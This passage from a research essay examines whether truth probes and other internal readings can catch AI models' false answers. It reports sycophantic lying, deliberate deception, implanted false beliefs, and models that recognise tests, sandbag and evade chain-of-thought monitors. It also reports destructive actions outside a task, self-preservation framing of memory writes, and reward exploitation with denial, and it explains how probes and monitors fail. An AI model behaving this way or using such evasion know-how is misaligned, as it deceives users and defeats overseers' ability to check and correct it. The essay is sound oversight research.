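In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied what they call sycophantic lying. Unlike authorship judgments and negated statements, these lies are attempts to please someone. They asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a short biography in which the user claimed relevant expertise and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted its reply as a lie. They paired each lie with a reply from a case with the same question and biography, where the user preferred a different answer and the model kept its original one.

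Probes trained on other kinds of truth, such as definitions, empirical facts, logic and facts about fictional worlds, transferred well to each other but poorly to these lies. Their AUROC on sycophantic lying was 0.74 in the pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the post-trained one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 0.74 before post-training and 0.59 after.

At these AUROCs, the probes would miss most such lies. If scores for honest and sycophantic replies were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 10% of honest replies would catch about 36% of sycophantic ones at an AUROC of 0.74 and about 20% at 0.62.

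A probe trained on all the kinds of truth together, including sycophantic lies, did well on all of them. The information was therefore present, but a probe trained without such lies did not find it. Ying and colleagues could predict almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) how well a probe would transfer from one kind of truth to another by calculating

**w**ₐᵀ **Σ** **w**ᵦ / √(**w**ₐᵀ **Σ** **w**ₐ · **w**ᵦᵀ **Σ** **w**ᵦ),

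where **w**ₐ is the transferred probe's list of weights, **w**ᵦ that of a probe trained on the new kind, and **Σ** the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It can explain a failure to transfer, but it can't warn a supervisor who has no labels for the new kind of question, because finding **w**ᵦ requires them.

The three papers conflict less than they first appear to, because their results come from different tokens in different situations. Du and colleagues read the last token of a quiz prompt, at a layer chosen because it encoded truth strongly. Laubrock found that authorship probes transferred between versions with little loss on the text's tokens, but with growing loss in the upper layers at the last token. Ying and colleagues read the model's reply after the user had pushed for a particular answer.

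All three results are consistent with post-training leaving the direction for plain facts mostly in place but changing how the model gets from the question to its answer. If so, the signal that separates an honest reply from one meant to please ends up further from the direction for plain facts. This explanation doesn't settle whether a sycophantic model still represents the right answer before it replies. Researchers could test this on the prompts with biographies by reading each candidate answer as a plain statement before the model replies. None of the three papers reports this test.

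The poor transfer may also arise because some of the missed "lies" are honest deference to an expert. If a user with a doctorate favours answer A, that is some evidence that A is correct. If the model comes to believe A as a result, its reply is not a lie, and a good truth probe should score the new answer as true.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides behavioural evidence that approval training mostly affects what models say. It measured the association between a model's claims and the facts it had been given, which were positive, negative or unknown. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the association fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after training for user satisfaction. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions, used to estimate its beliefs, suggested that training had reduced its commitment to reporting the truth more than its knowledge of the truth. The paper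 did not estimate these beliefs from activations, so a probe might give a different result.

A supervisor can collect examples of sycophancy for a probe without knowing any correct answers, by asking each question with and without the user's opinion and recording when the model's answer changes. This makes approval-seeking one of the more promising cases for superhuman models. But the method covers only falsehoods that something in the prompt triggers. If training has taught the model to give everyone the same popular answer, removing the user's opinion will not change it.

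### Deliberate deception

Deception seems at first to be the kind of misalignment best suited to internal readings, because a model has to keep track of the truth to lie about it. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will get about half of them wrong. To get 90% wrong, it must have information about the right answers. A model that lies only when the truth would get it into trouble also needs this information, because it has to work out whether the truth would do so.

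Lying is usually defined as saying what one believes to be false, so a model that is merely mistaken is not lying. This definition supports the argument. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether a model's statements contradict beliefs that it holds consistently across related questions, and reports that larger models pass the consistency checks more often. If the belief exists before the lie, whatever causes the false answer acts late enough for a probe to find the truth.

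Some deceptive policies do not require the AI to know the truth when it speaks, so the argument covers less than it seems to. In the SmartVault, an AI could report every night that the diamond is safe, whatever happened. If thieves succeed on one night in a hundred, its reports are false 1% of the time, and they do not depend on where the diamond is. An AI that helped with the theft must have represented the theft while planning it, but could write the report afterwards without representing it again. A probe might then find no sign of the theft in the activations from writing the report, though it would find one in the activations from planning.

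A deceptive model might also track something close to the truth, such as which claims its supervisors can check. On questions where they can check everything, it would tell the same lies as a model that tracks the truth.

The context of a lie can also make probes less accurate. Ying and colleagues paired simple true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement was the one that departed from what the user asked for. Probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of about 0.55 on this set. If they had still detected whether the statements were true, their AUROC would have been far above or far below 0.5. The probes of Cooney and colleagues also lost much of their accuracy on models trained to hide a belief. In both cases, the model could have tracked the truth without the probe detecting it.

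In arguing that researchers could read a superhuman model's beliefs, Burns explicitly assumes that the model does not try to obscure its representations. He also wrote that his results did not show that the method could detect lies by an actively deceptive model, and that researchers lacked good ways to test this. The argument that a model must keep track of the truth in order to lie does not remove the need for this assumption, because a model could know the truth and still obscure how it represents it.

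### Beliefs that training has changed

Researchers can deliberately give a model false beliefs through synthetic document fine-tuning. They have a language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, then train another model on them as if they were ordinary text. Developers might use this to convince a model that it isn't being tested when it is. Researchers can also use it to test directly what happens to internal readings when training changes the belief itself.

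Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in this way, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The least plausible included gravity weakening with the cube of distance. Some of the others concerned recent events, and some were subtle, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. After the fine-tuning, the models used most of the false facts in their reasoning and defended them when another model argued against them.

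The researchers then trained a truth probe on ordinary general knowledge and applied it to pairs of statements, one matching the implanted fact and the other the real one. They counted the implant as successful only when the probe labeled the implanted statement true and the real one false. This happened in most cases for most of the facts, but not for the most blatantly false ones. If a supervisor had used this probe to check such a model's answers, it would usually have confirmed them.

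Suppose changed beliefs make a model wrong on 10% of questions, and a probe repeats all of these errors and also disagrees with 20% of the model's right answers. The probe is then wrong on 28% of questions, and the correlation *r* between its errors and the model's is about 0.53, the maximum for these error rates. Their disagreements reveal none of the model's errors. The answers that the probe agrees with are right only 88% of the time, compared with 90% for all the model's answers.

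Slocum and colleagues also tried a harder test, in which a probe had to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, including implanted true ones. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, trained a probe on every topic except one, and tested it on the one left out. The probe identified most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. It may also have responded to the style of the synthetic documents, which use more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. Training the probe requires knowing which of the other facts are false, so it would be hard to use on errors that nobody has identified.

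Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found the same pattern with a different internal measurement. They used the Jacobian lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter model as it processed text asserting a false fact. These words appeared clearly in the original model but not in a model fine-tuned on documents about that fact. In the fine-tuned model, they still appeared for false facts it had not been trained on. The fine-tuning had therefore changed the model's assessment of one claim, and the lens could still detect other false claims.

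They then trained a model on documents about roughly ten thousand false facts, so that it would believe any fact that appeared in a special tag in the prompt. The trained model treated a new false fact as its own knowledge on 86% of simple questions, up from 9% for the original model. The lens showed almost no sign that the model registered the tagged fact as false. A low reading on the lens does not prove belief, but here the model's behaviour also suggests it.

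In both this model and the quirky ones, a cue in the prompt determines whether the model asserts the truth or a falsehood. Naming Bob changed the quirky models' answers but mostly left the truth readable from their internal representations, whereas the tag seems to have changed that reading too. One likely reason is that the quirky models learned to give a character's answers to questions, while the tagged model learned to predict whole documents from a world in which the fact was true. Whether the internal representation stays intact may therefore depend as much on what the training rewards as on whether the resulting output is false.

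A prompt alone can also change a probe's output. Slocum and colleagues found that persuasive system prompts asserting their false facts also flipped the standard truth probes on most of those facts. Yet the prompted models often gave up the claims when challenged or told to reason from first principles. The probes seem to have tracked what the context presented as true, not what the model would maintain on reflection. Sturgeon and colleagues, by contrast, found that prompts assigning a role changed probe outputs little. A model playing Aristotle can keep his opinions separate from the facts, but a prompt that presents a falsehood as established knowledge makes no such distinction.

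A model's beliefs can change even when nobody implants new ones. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. This caused a large and broad shift in how the model represented truth. A supervisor therefore can't assume that misalignment changes a model's answers without changing how it represents the world.

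An earlier version of the model may help a supervisor find beliefs that later training introduced, because it will not have them. The supervisor could run the same question through both versions and investigate where the readings differ. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that comparing the activations of two versions could reveal what the fine-tuning was about, including implanted false facts. The traces became weaker when the researchers used fewer documents or mixed in unrelated text, which is closer to how developers usually train models. The comparison would also miss beliefs that the model acquired from misleading text in pretraining, because both versions would have them.

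### Truths the model never computed or holds in other concepts

A model can also be wrong because it doesn't know. Laubrock's tests included statements about a wide range of facts, where the main limit was what the model knew. The pretrained OLMo 2 reached an AUROC of 0.90 with its answers and 0.94 with a probe, so the answers reflected most of what the probe could find. Post-training changed the answers little in most of the models. In OLMo 3, the answers and the probe both got worse. A probe on such questions makes many of the same mistakes as the answers because the model lacks the knowledge that both depend on.

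When the model doesn't represent whether a claim is true, the probe still produces a score. A plausible claim may score high for the same reason that the model outputs it, so the supervisor would see the probe and the answer agree when both reflect the same guess. Random scores would not be much better. They wouldn't systematically confirm the model's answers, but their disagreements with the model would contain no information about which answers are false.

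Asking the model directly whether a statement is correct may lead it to compute truths that it otherwise wouldn't. In the quirky-model experiments, adding a final question of this kind restored much of the probes' accuracy. This only helps with truths that the model is able to compute.

A superhuman model's knowledge of chemistry may involve quantities that chemists have no names for, so it may be poorly connected to sentences, as Burns worried. If the model answers a chemist's question wrongly because it translated its own knowledge badly, a probe on the same mistranslated sentence is likely to be wrong too. If the sentence never becomes connected to that knowledge, both the answer and the probe's output may instead reflect what chemists would say. In either case, the supervisor could see the probe agree with a wrong answer, even though the model predicts the reaction correctly when asked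 to simulate it.

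## Using internal readings in evaluation, monitoring and training

A developer with a probe that detects some of a model's false answers can apply it once to the finished model, run it on every answer the model gives in use, or turn its output into labels or rewards for further training. All three uses rely on the probe making different mistakes from the model, but training on the probe's output can remove that difference.

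### A check, an alarm and a training signal

In a held-out check, the developer trains the model without the probe and compares the model's answers with the probe's readings only after training ends. The model had no opportunity to adapt to the probe, so errors in the answers and the readings stay as independent as the model's structure allows.

Repeating the check reduces this independence. Suppose a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing, and the developer retrains after every failure and releases the first model that passes. If retraining never removes the misalignment and each attempt is an independent draw, the chance that a misaligned model passes within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 bases part of its safety argument on the claim that the company's alignment assessment faces little risk from contamination or Goodhart's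 law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it.

An alarm runs while the model is in use and sends a reviewer any answer that disagrees with the internal reading. This also keeps the reading's errors independent of the answer's, provided the reviewed answers aren't used for training. But developers have good reason to train on them, because they are examples of the model's actual mistakes.

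The table continues the earlier example, in which the model is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, the probe is wrong on 20%, and their errors are independent. In the middle column, a perfect reviewer settles every disagreement between the model and the probe, and training on the results removes the model errors this exposes, on new questions too. In the last column, training continues until the model's answers always match the probe's readings. The probe's readings stay the same throughout.

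| | Before training | After training on reviewed disagreements | After training to match the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Model and probe disagree | 26% | 18% | 0% |
| Model's errors revealed by disagreement | 8 in 10 | none | none |

Training on reviewed disagreements makes the model much more accurate, but the probe is also wrong wherever the model is still wrong. Every remaining disagreement is therefore a false alarm. The correlation between their errors has risen from 0 to 0.29, the maximum possible at these error rates, and the model's answers are right slightly less often when the probe agrees with them than they are on average.

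Training the model to match the probe makes it worse, because the probe was less accurate than the model. A real model might not copy all of the probe's mistakes, though. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) cite research in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels avoided some of the errors in those labels. They expect models to learn systematic errors more readily, especially when a simple rule such as "agree with the user" earns a lot of reward. Systematic errors are also the ones a supervisor most needs a second source to catch.

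If the developer computes the reward from the activations of the model being trained, training can change the activations as well as the answers. For a linear probe with weights **w**, adding α**w** to the activations raises the score by α|**w**|², whether or not the answer becomes more accurate. Training may therefore teach the model to produce activations that look truthful. The developer can prevent this by computing the reward from the activations of a frozen earlier copy, but the new model can still learn the probe's mistakes.

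### Whether to train on readings or keep them in reserve

The main argument for training on readings is that detecting a false answer does not stop the model from giving it again. In the example, reviewing every disagreement lowers the final error rate as much as training on the reviewed answers does, but someone has to review 26% of answers indefinitely. Where human labels are wrong, a reading may also be the only available signal for the true answer, and a developer who doesn't train on it will keep rewarding the false one.

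The argument for keeping some readings out of training is that a developer needs a way to check whether training removed a problem or only hid it. If the model has learned to satisfy a probe, a good score on that probe can't show which happened. The remaining errors may be few, but they could include the most harmful ones.

A developer could train a model on one probe and check it with another, but this works only if the second probe doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Johnston and colleagues found that anomaly detectors based on activations succeeded and failed on nearly the same tasks, which suggests that probes could share mistakes too. The second check probably needs a different kind of method or different training data, not just another probe on the same layer.

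Developers can also use a reading to find the cause of a problem and fix that, as with the badly translated training data that led an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer in Russian. Correcting such data improves the model without rewarding it for producing good readings. Developers are still acting on the reading, so repeated rounds will gradually select for models whose readings look good, but this selection is far weaker than when the reading is used to score every response during reinforcement learning.

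### Marks's proposal for classifiers that behave identically

Sam Marks, who won one of ARC's prizes for the idea of requiring continuous answers, has also proposed using internal evidence to choose between two classifiers whose outputs are the same. Let *D* be all the inputs a classifier might face, and *D*ₐ the ones on which the supervisor has evidence. The classifiers are behaviourally identical on *D*ₐ if

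*C*₁(*x*) = *C*₂(*x*) for every *x* in *D*ₐ.

The task is to work out which of the two classifiers is more accurate on all of *D*, without any labelled example on which they differ. For instance, one classifier might identify true statements while the other identifies statements that clever people believe, and *D*ₐ might contain only statements that people can check. In the hard version, the supervisor sees no inputs from outside *D*ₐ. In the relaxed version, the supervisor can see such inputs but not the correct answers.

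Marks and his co-authors trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to distinguish professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier for gender would fit the labels just as well. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier was 87% accurate for gender and only 62% for profession.

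The researchers then looked for this fault without using the balanced set. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found the 67 features with the most influence on the classifier's output and examined the texts that activated each one. Fifty-five of the features seemed to concern gender. Setting those features to zero raised accuracy for profession to 89%, and retraining the classifier without them on the original one-sided data raised it to 93%. A classifier trained on balanced data did no better.

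This kind of evidence can be useful even if two sources agree on every question the supervisor can check, because it is about how a classifier reaches its answers. A supervisor could apply the same method to a truth probe to see whether it relies on features that represent human opinion.

One critic objected that the researchers had built and interpreted the features using a large collection of general text, which probably included male nurses and female professors. If so, they had used information that the hard version forbids. Marks expected the one-sided biographies to be enough, since they make it easy to recognise a feature that responds to female pronouns. Those biographies could not strictly rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to nurses, but he thought this hypothesis was odd. He conceded that such ambiguities could be more serious in larger models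 with subtler faults.

Another critic questioned whether the proposal counts as scalable oversight, which usually means judging what a model did in a particular case, not predicting its behaviour in other cases. Marks largely agreed, but thought the method could also help supervisors notice bad outputs that look good.

Marks himself expected that the method would not separate truth from human opinion. The researchers recognised gender features by reading the texts that activated them, but a feature for "true" and one for "true according to clever people" would be active on the same checkable texts. The supervisor could not tell these features apart by reading those texts, and so would have the same problem as with the original two classifiers. A critic suggested that some features would still be suspicious. One example is a feature for how clever the questioner is, if it affected which answer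 the model chose and not just the wording.

Marks therefore favoured starting with tampered measurements. In the SmartVault, a classifier for "the camera shows a diamond" must always use information about the camera, while a classifier for "the diamond is there" need not. A supervisor may find it much easier to recognise a feature about cameras than to separate truth from expert opinion. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has published a benchmark for measurement tampering. The biography experiment is encouraging, but gender is an unusually easy feature to recognise, and the model was very small.

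### Internal evidence in the system cards of 2026

Anthropic repeatedly used internal readings in its 2026 system cards, the reports developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. It mainly looked for things a model represented but did not write. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, the company used natural language autoencoders to describe the model's activations. The descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that other methods supported this finding.

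A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic therefore repeated behavioural tests on Opus 4.6 while suppressing its internal representations of being evaluated. When Anthropic did the same with Opus 4.7, deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in earlier models. Anthropic considered this moderately concerning but released the model.

In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The model's internal representations indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This makes an innocent mistake less likely, which the actions alone could not establish.

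Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a larger search. A Claude model read natural-language descriptions of Opus 5's activations and looked for information that conflicted with Opus 5's written reasoning or was missing from its visible behaviour. Another Claude model grouped the findings, and people reviewed the result. In one example, Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. The descriptions of its activations at that point referred to what a grader might want, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned a grader.

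Thinking about a grader was one of six recurring themes. The descriptions also suggested that Opus 5 recognised some of its actions as destructive or outside its task, and some requests as attempts to manipulate it. It sometimes represented a user as having consented to a destructive action when the user had not, and sometimes treated writing to its memory files as self-preservation.

The remaining theme, invented facts, is closest to the decorrelation claim. When Opus 5 invented facts, the descriptions indicated that it represented them as invented. A supervisor with such a reading could have learned that an answer was unreliable without knowing the correct answer.

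However, Anthropic searched mostly transcripts that its behavioural monitors had already flagged, so the results cannot show how often the reader would catch fabrications the monitors missed or raise false alarms on ordinary answers. The activations also came from an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 than the released one.

Using Claude models at several stages could introduce shared errors. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the same concern about an earlier assessment, since evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. For example, if the description writer and the investigator both expect an expense task to have a grader, they could agree that Opus 5 was thinking about a grader even if it wasn't.

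Internal evidence seems to have had a supporting role in Anthropic's final judgments. The company rated the alignment risk from Opus 5 as very low, partly because it had given Fable 5 the same rating and Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. The internal analysis appears in the part of the card on whether the behavioural assessment is reliable. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The models' behaviour therefore changed the rating, rather than a reading of their activations. Later that month, Anthropic kept the rating at low for Opus 5.5.

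### Written reasoning

The model's chain of thought is the most obvious alternative to its activations as a second source. It can show why the model gave an answer, and a person or another model can read it without training a probe. In tests by Cooney and colleagues, access to the chain of thought helped a judge beat both probes, although they had chosen examples in which it revealed the hidden belief.

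The chain of thought is also an output, so a model that gives a misleading answer can leave out of its reasoning whatever would expose it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's monitors.

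OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, which suggests the risk may be largely limited to tasks requiring little reasoning. It also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. The findings about evasion therefore mostly concern what Astra can do when told to evade monitors, not what it usually does. But *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card as reporting a decline on its standard monitorability tests, which measure how much evidence of misbehaviour the reasoning contains. OpenAI concludes that developers need to audit alignment using more than the chain of thought.

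The trend has continued at OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company found GPT-6.2 Astra evades these monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. He expects such monitoring will soon have little value in the cases that matter most. More encouragingly, the UK's AI Security Institute found a discrepancy between reasoning and output in 1.6% of its tests of Opus 5, compared with 15.6% for Mythos 5. These tests asked models to continue sabotaging safety research that was already under way, so they cover only one kind of misbehaviour.

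Changes in architecture could make written reasoning less informative even if no model tries to evade monitoring. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through some layers repeatedly and can therefore do more computation before writing a token. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes several safety experts who worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow their models' reasoning. Internal readings would then be more important, because more of the reasoning would exist only in activations. But researchers would have to check that their methods still work when layers run several times.

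### Assistants trained to supervise other models

Another option is to train models specifically to help people supervise. Transluce, a research organisation, argues that this can work without waiting for more capable general models, because many supervision tasks are hard to do but easy to check. For example, finding a prompt that makes a model give dangerous advice may take a long search, but recognising that the advice is dangerous takes only a moment. Developers can therefore train an assistant on many such tasks and reward each success.

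Transluce trained an assistant based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to describe what kinds of text activate a particular neuron. It did this better than GPT-4, a much larger general model. The descriptions were scored on how well a language model could use them to predict the neuron's actual activity, so the score did not simply reflect a model's opinion. The assistant could still raise its score by writing descriptions that suited the language model making the predictions.

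These assistants can search far more behaviour than people can. Whether they share the supervised model's mistakes depends on how their developers check their work. Scores based on measured activity or experimental results come from outside the models. But if a language model judges whether behaviour is harmful, its mistakes enter the assistant's training, and Goel and colleagues found that such judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Some of the most worrying problems, such as a programming trick that fools experts, are hard to check even once found. Transluce hopes to break these down into simpler parts that people can verify. If an assistant is used in training, the model may learn to fool it, just as it may learn to fool a probe.

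### A second persona trained to report

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) add a reporter to the model itself. They train a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model answers. The system then turns them on and adds a trigger, and the resulting "honest persona" reviews the answer. Because the persona cannot affect that answer, developers can make it as suspicious as they like without making the model less useful.

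They tested this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations, and to deny doing so. The model never admitted this when asked to review itself. With the extra weights, it detected 96.6% of the affected answers and correctly passed 95.3% of the others. An ordinary Llama model, which had no information about the quirks, detected only 46.1% of the affected answers from the text.

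The persona therefore used knowledge that an outside reader did not have, but it did not necessarily read the activations that produced the answer. In the most accurate version, the extra weights were also active while the system reprocessed the conversation, which changed the activations. That version had an overall accuracy of 96%, compared with 85 to 87% for a version that preserved the original activations. Much of the persona's advantage may have come from information about the quirks stored in the model's weights.

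Some of the persona's accuracy also comes from surface clues. To estimate how much, Dietz and colleagues paired answers with the wrong system prompts, the instructions that had encouraged or discouraged misbehaviour. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points for a Gemma model trained and tested on its own answers, but by 4.5 points for one trained and tested on a Qwen model's answers. The second model had no access to the reasoning behind answers it had not written, so the researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to the first model's access to its own reasoning. They call this estimate approximate.

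On a Qwen model, the persona also beat linear probes on kinds of misbehaviour left out of training, scoring 90.6% against 81.0%. It was poor at detecting fabricated statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false. Anthropic's readings of Opus 5 suggest the opposite, but they came from a different model and selected transcripts.

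The persona shares nearly all its weights with the model, so it will probably share any factual error the model learned in training. It can help when the model represents the correct answer internally but has learned not to report it. An automated tester that tried to manipulate only the main model did not fool the persona in 30 attempts, but one that targeted the persona succeeded after about four attempts on average. Adding a sentence about the attack to the persona's instructions kept the attack from succeeding in 50 attempts on a Qwen model but made no difference on a Gemma model.

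### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

Harris and colleagues try to prevent the model from learning its evaluators' errors. In evaluation-conditioned training, each training example includes a description of the evaluator who will judge it, including that evaluator's weaknesses. When people later use the model, the prompt describes a much better evaluator. They hope the model will have learned to tailor its answers to the evaluator described, and so will use what it knows to satisfy one who cannot be fooled.

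In one experiment, a small Qwen model had to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility *s*, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training:

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| User's answer is right | the larger of 1 and *s* | 0 |
| User's answer is wrong | *s* | 1 |

A model that isn't given *s* gains little by checking the sum. If *s* is spread evenly over its range, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as correcting it. A model given a description of *s* can learn to agree with the wrong answer when *s* is above 1 and correct it when *s* is below 1.

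When given a description of a completely unsuggestible evaluator (*s* = 0), the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, of which six worked well and three failed. The test also required little generalisation, because telling the truth earned the most reward whenever *s* was below 1, and the model had already seen many such examples. A supervisor of a superhuman model would have no examples judged by an evaluator who could check everything.

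In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a Llama model on politically biased articles with labels describing each article's slant. When they asked the model for unbiased writing, its output was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the labels. The labels prevented only part of the drop in even-handedness, since the original Llama model, which had not trained on the biased articles, scored 82.0%.

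This method does not add an independent source, because the answer still comes from the same model, which learns from the same flawed feedback. The comparison could still be useful. If the model's answer changes when the prompt describes a stricter evaluator, the original answer may have been an attempt to please, and the supervisor can send it for review. The comparison will not catch errors that the model itself believes, because those answers will stay the same.

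Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, would instead correct the feedback by modelling what the evaluator believed. In a well-known failure, people watching a simulated robot hand thought it had grasped a ball when it was only in front of it, and rewarded it. If a developer knows that the evaluator saw a successful grasp, it can treat the reward as praise for grasping and not for what the hand actually did. Formally, the evaluator's feedback on an observation *o* is

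Σ ε(*o*, *f*) · *R*(*f*),

where ε(*o*, *f*) is how strongly the evaluator believes feature *f* to be present and *R*(*f*) is how much they value it. With enough varied feedback and a good model of ε, a developer can work out *R* and apply it to the features that are actually present.

In theoretical work, Lang and Forré suggest using a foundation model's internal features to model the evaluator's beliefs, if a linear map can translate those features into the evaluator's concepts. A representation of human opinion would then be useful, although it is something to avoid when building a truth probe. But applying the corrected values also requires knowing whether the hand really grasped the ball. When people cannot tell, that information has to come from elsewhere, perhaps the model's activations.
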